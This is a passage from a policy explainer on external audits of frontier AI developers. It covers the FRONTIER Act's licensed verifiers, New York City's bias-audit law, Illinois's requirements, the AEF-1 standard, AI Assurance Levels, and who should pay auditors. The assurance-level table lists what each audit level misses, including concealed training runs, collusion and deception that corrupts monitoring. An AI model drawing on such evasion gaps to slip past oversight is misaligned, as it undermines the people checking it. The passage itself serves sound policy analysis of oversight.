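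The bill would partly address disputes over redaction by letting officials read the full report and ask the Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for AI security to review a cut that seemed too broad. If it had been law, someone other than Anthropic could have checked the cuts to METR's October assessment. But the review would cover only whether a cut fits one of the permitted reasons, which include protecting trade secrets, so many of Anthropic's redactions might have survived.

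The standard for a safe model is harder to defend. Safeguards count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh faster medical research, for example, against a small chance of mass deaths, and no agreed method exists for doing so. A very useful model could also pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful one to fail.

Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. This would encourage firms to enter a new market, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. The main substitute would be the threat of losing the licence. The government would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

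The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* welcomes the idea of competing verifiers, which it expects to attract former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. An earlier draft of the bill met industry resistance, including a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

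The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A weakened version of the bill could therefore require less auditing than Illinois has already required.

### How an audit duty worked in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

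In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, possibly because employers with worse results did not publish them.

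The count is now old, but a review by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that enforcement was still weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the right department.

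Illinois will probably avoid part of this problem. It uses computing power and revenue to determine who needs an audit, so developers have less room to exempt themselves. From January 2027, large developers must also register with the state, which will make it easy to notice when a registered company hasn't submitted a report. The state will still need people who can judge the quality of the reports it receives.

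### AEF-1 and the AI Assurance Levels

The new audit laws specify little about how thorough an audit must be. Illinois's law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but these barely exist for AI. AEF-1 is an early attempt to set minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce, METR, RAND and five other groups founded in December 2025. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 emphasises the evaluator's independence, rules out payment that depends on the result, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers the terms of access, such as how evaluators may use what they see.

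These conditions help readers judge whether an evaluator was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but not whether the tests were any good. Evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, and following it is voluntary.

Brundage and colleagues address thoroughness with four AI Assurance Levels. These describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe access.

| Level | Main evidence | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
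|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of black-box tests on several versions, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, internal records, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
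| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, training data, and any staff or records the auditor needs | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

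Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, for example those whose systems were within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They think AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and that, with large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

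Neither recommended level would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditor, so neither offers much assurance to a customer or regulator who suspects fraud. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use, but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. These levels are a reasonable place to start, since carelessness can also be dangerous and takes much less work to find.

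AAL-2 audits are a small expense for the largest companies. At $1 million a year, three annual audits would cost about 0.03% of the $10 billion that the FRONTIER Act uses as its top spending threshold. But the estimated price is also about the same as Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation, so the fine alone gives a developer little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit.

Under the proposal, an auditor should also draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, if a company withholds evidence without good reason. The audit should state which changes to the system would invalidate its findings, and its certification should lapse when one of them occurs.

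### Amodei's plan and the White House agreement

In November 2026 Dario Amodei called for legislation to make outside testing compulsory for the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

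The charge is weakest against the audits. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford a $1 million audit, and smaller ones would be exempt under a threshold like Illinois's. The charge is stronger against the power to block training, because the leading companies could influence what counts as risky and so hold back a rival. Anthropic would also face the rules it proposes, but it could still benefit from them. Congress could reduce the danger by letting people with no stake in any developer choose the tests and thresholds.

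Much of the embedded work currently depends on promises, such as the White House agreement that OpenAI cited for its November pilots. An evaluator that loses access under such an arrangement has no regulator to appeal to.

### Who pays the auditor and who chooses

Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Each bans fees that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and they cite the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. At AAL-3, they would no longer allow the audited company to pay the auditor.

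| Who pays | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Money is available at once | The auditor wants the next contract |
| Donors | The developer controls none of the money | Donors may have interests of their own, and funding can dry up |
| A shared industry fund or levy | No single developer controls the fee | The industry as a whole may keep the fund small or friendly |
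| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care mainly about losses they have insured |
| Business customers | They want to know whether the product is safe to use | They may ignore harm to other people |
| A pool run by a regulator | The regulator can assign the auditor | It may be slow or short of expertise |

Tech Policy Press favours a shared fund because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support a larger field. A fund would still leave developers with influence over audits if they could pick a friendly auditor and have the fund pay. A developer could pay for an audit without gaining much influence if a regulator chose the auditor and fixed the fee. The FRONTIER Act's licences are a compromise because the government would exclude unsuitable verifiers but let each company choose among the rest.

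Financial auditing offers other safeguards. Auditors keep audits separate from consulting, staff observe cooling-off periods, and a public body can discipline firms that do poor work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

A limit on the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client would be hard to apply to AI. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of the fees may threaten the auditor's independence. To stay below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size, and there are few leading AI developers. An auditor could also work for smaller AI companies or in other industries, but a specialist in the most advanced models would probably depend on a handful of companies for most of its fees. Paying these specialists through a fund or a regulator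 would protect their independence better than a cap on fees.
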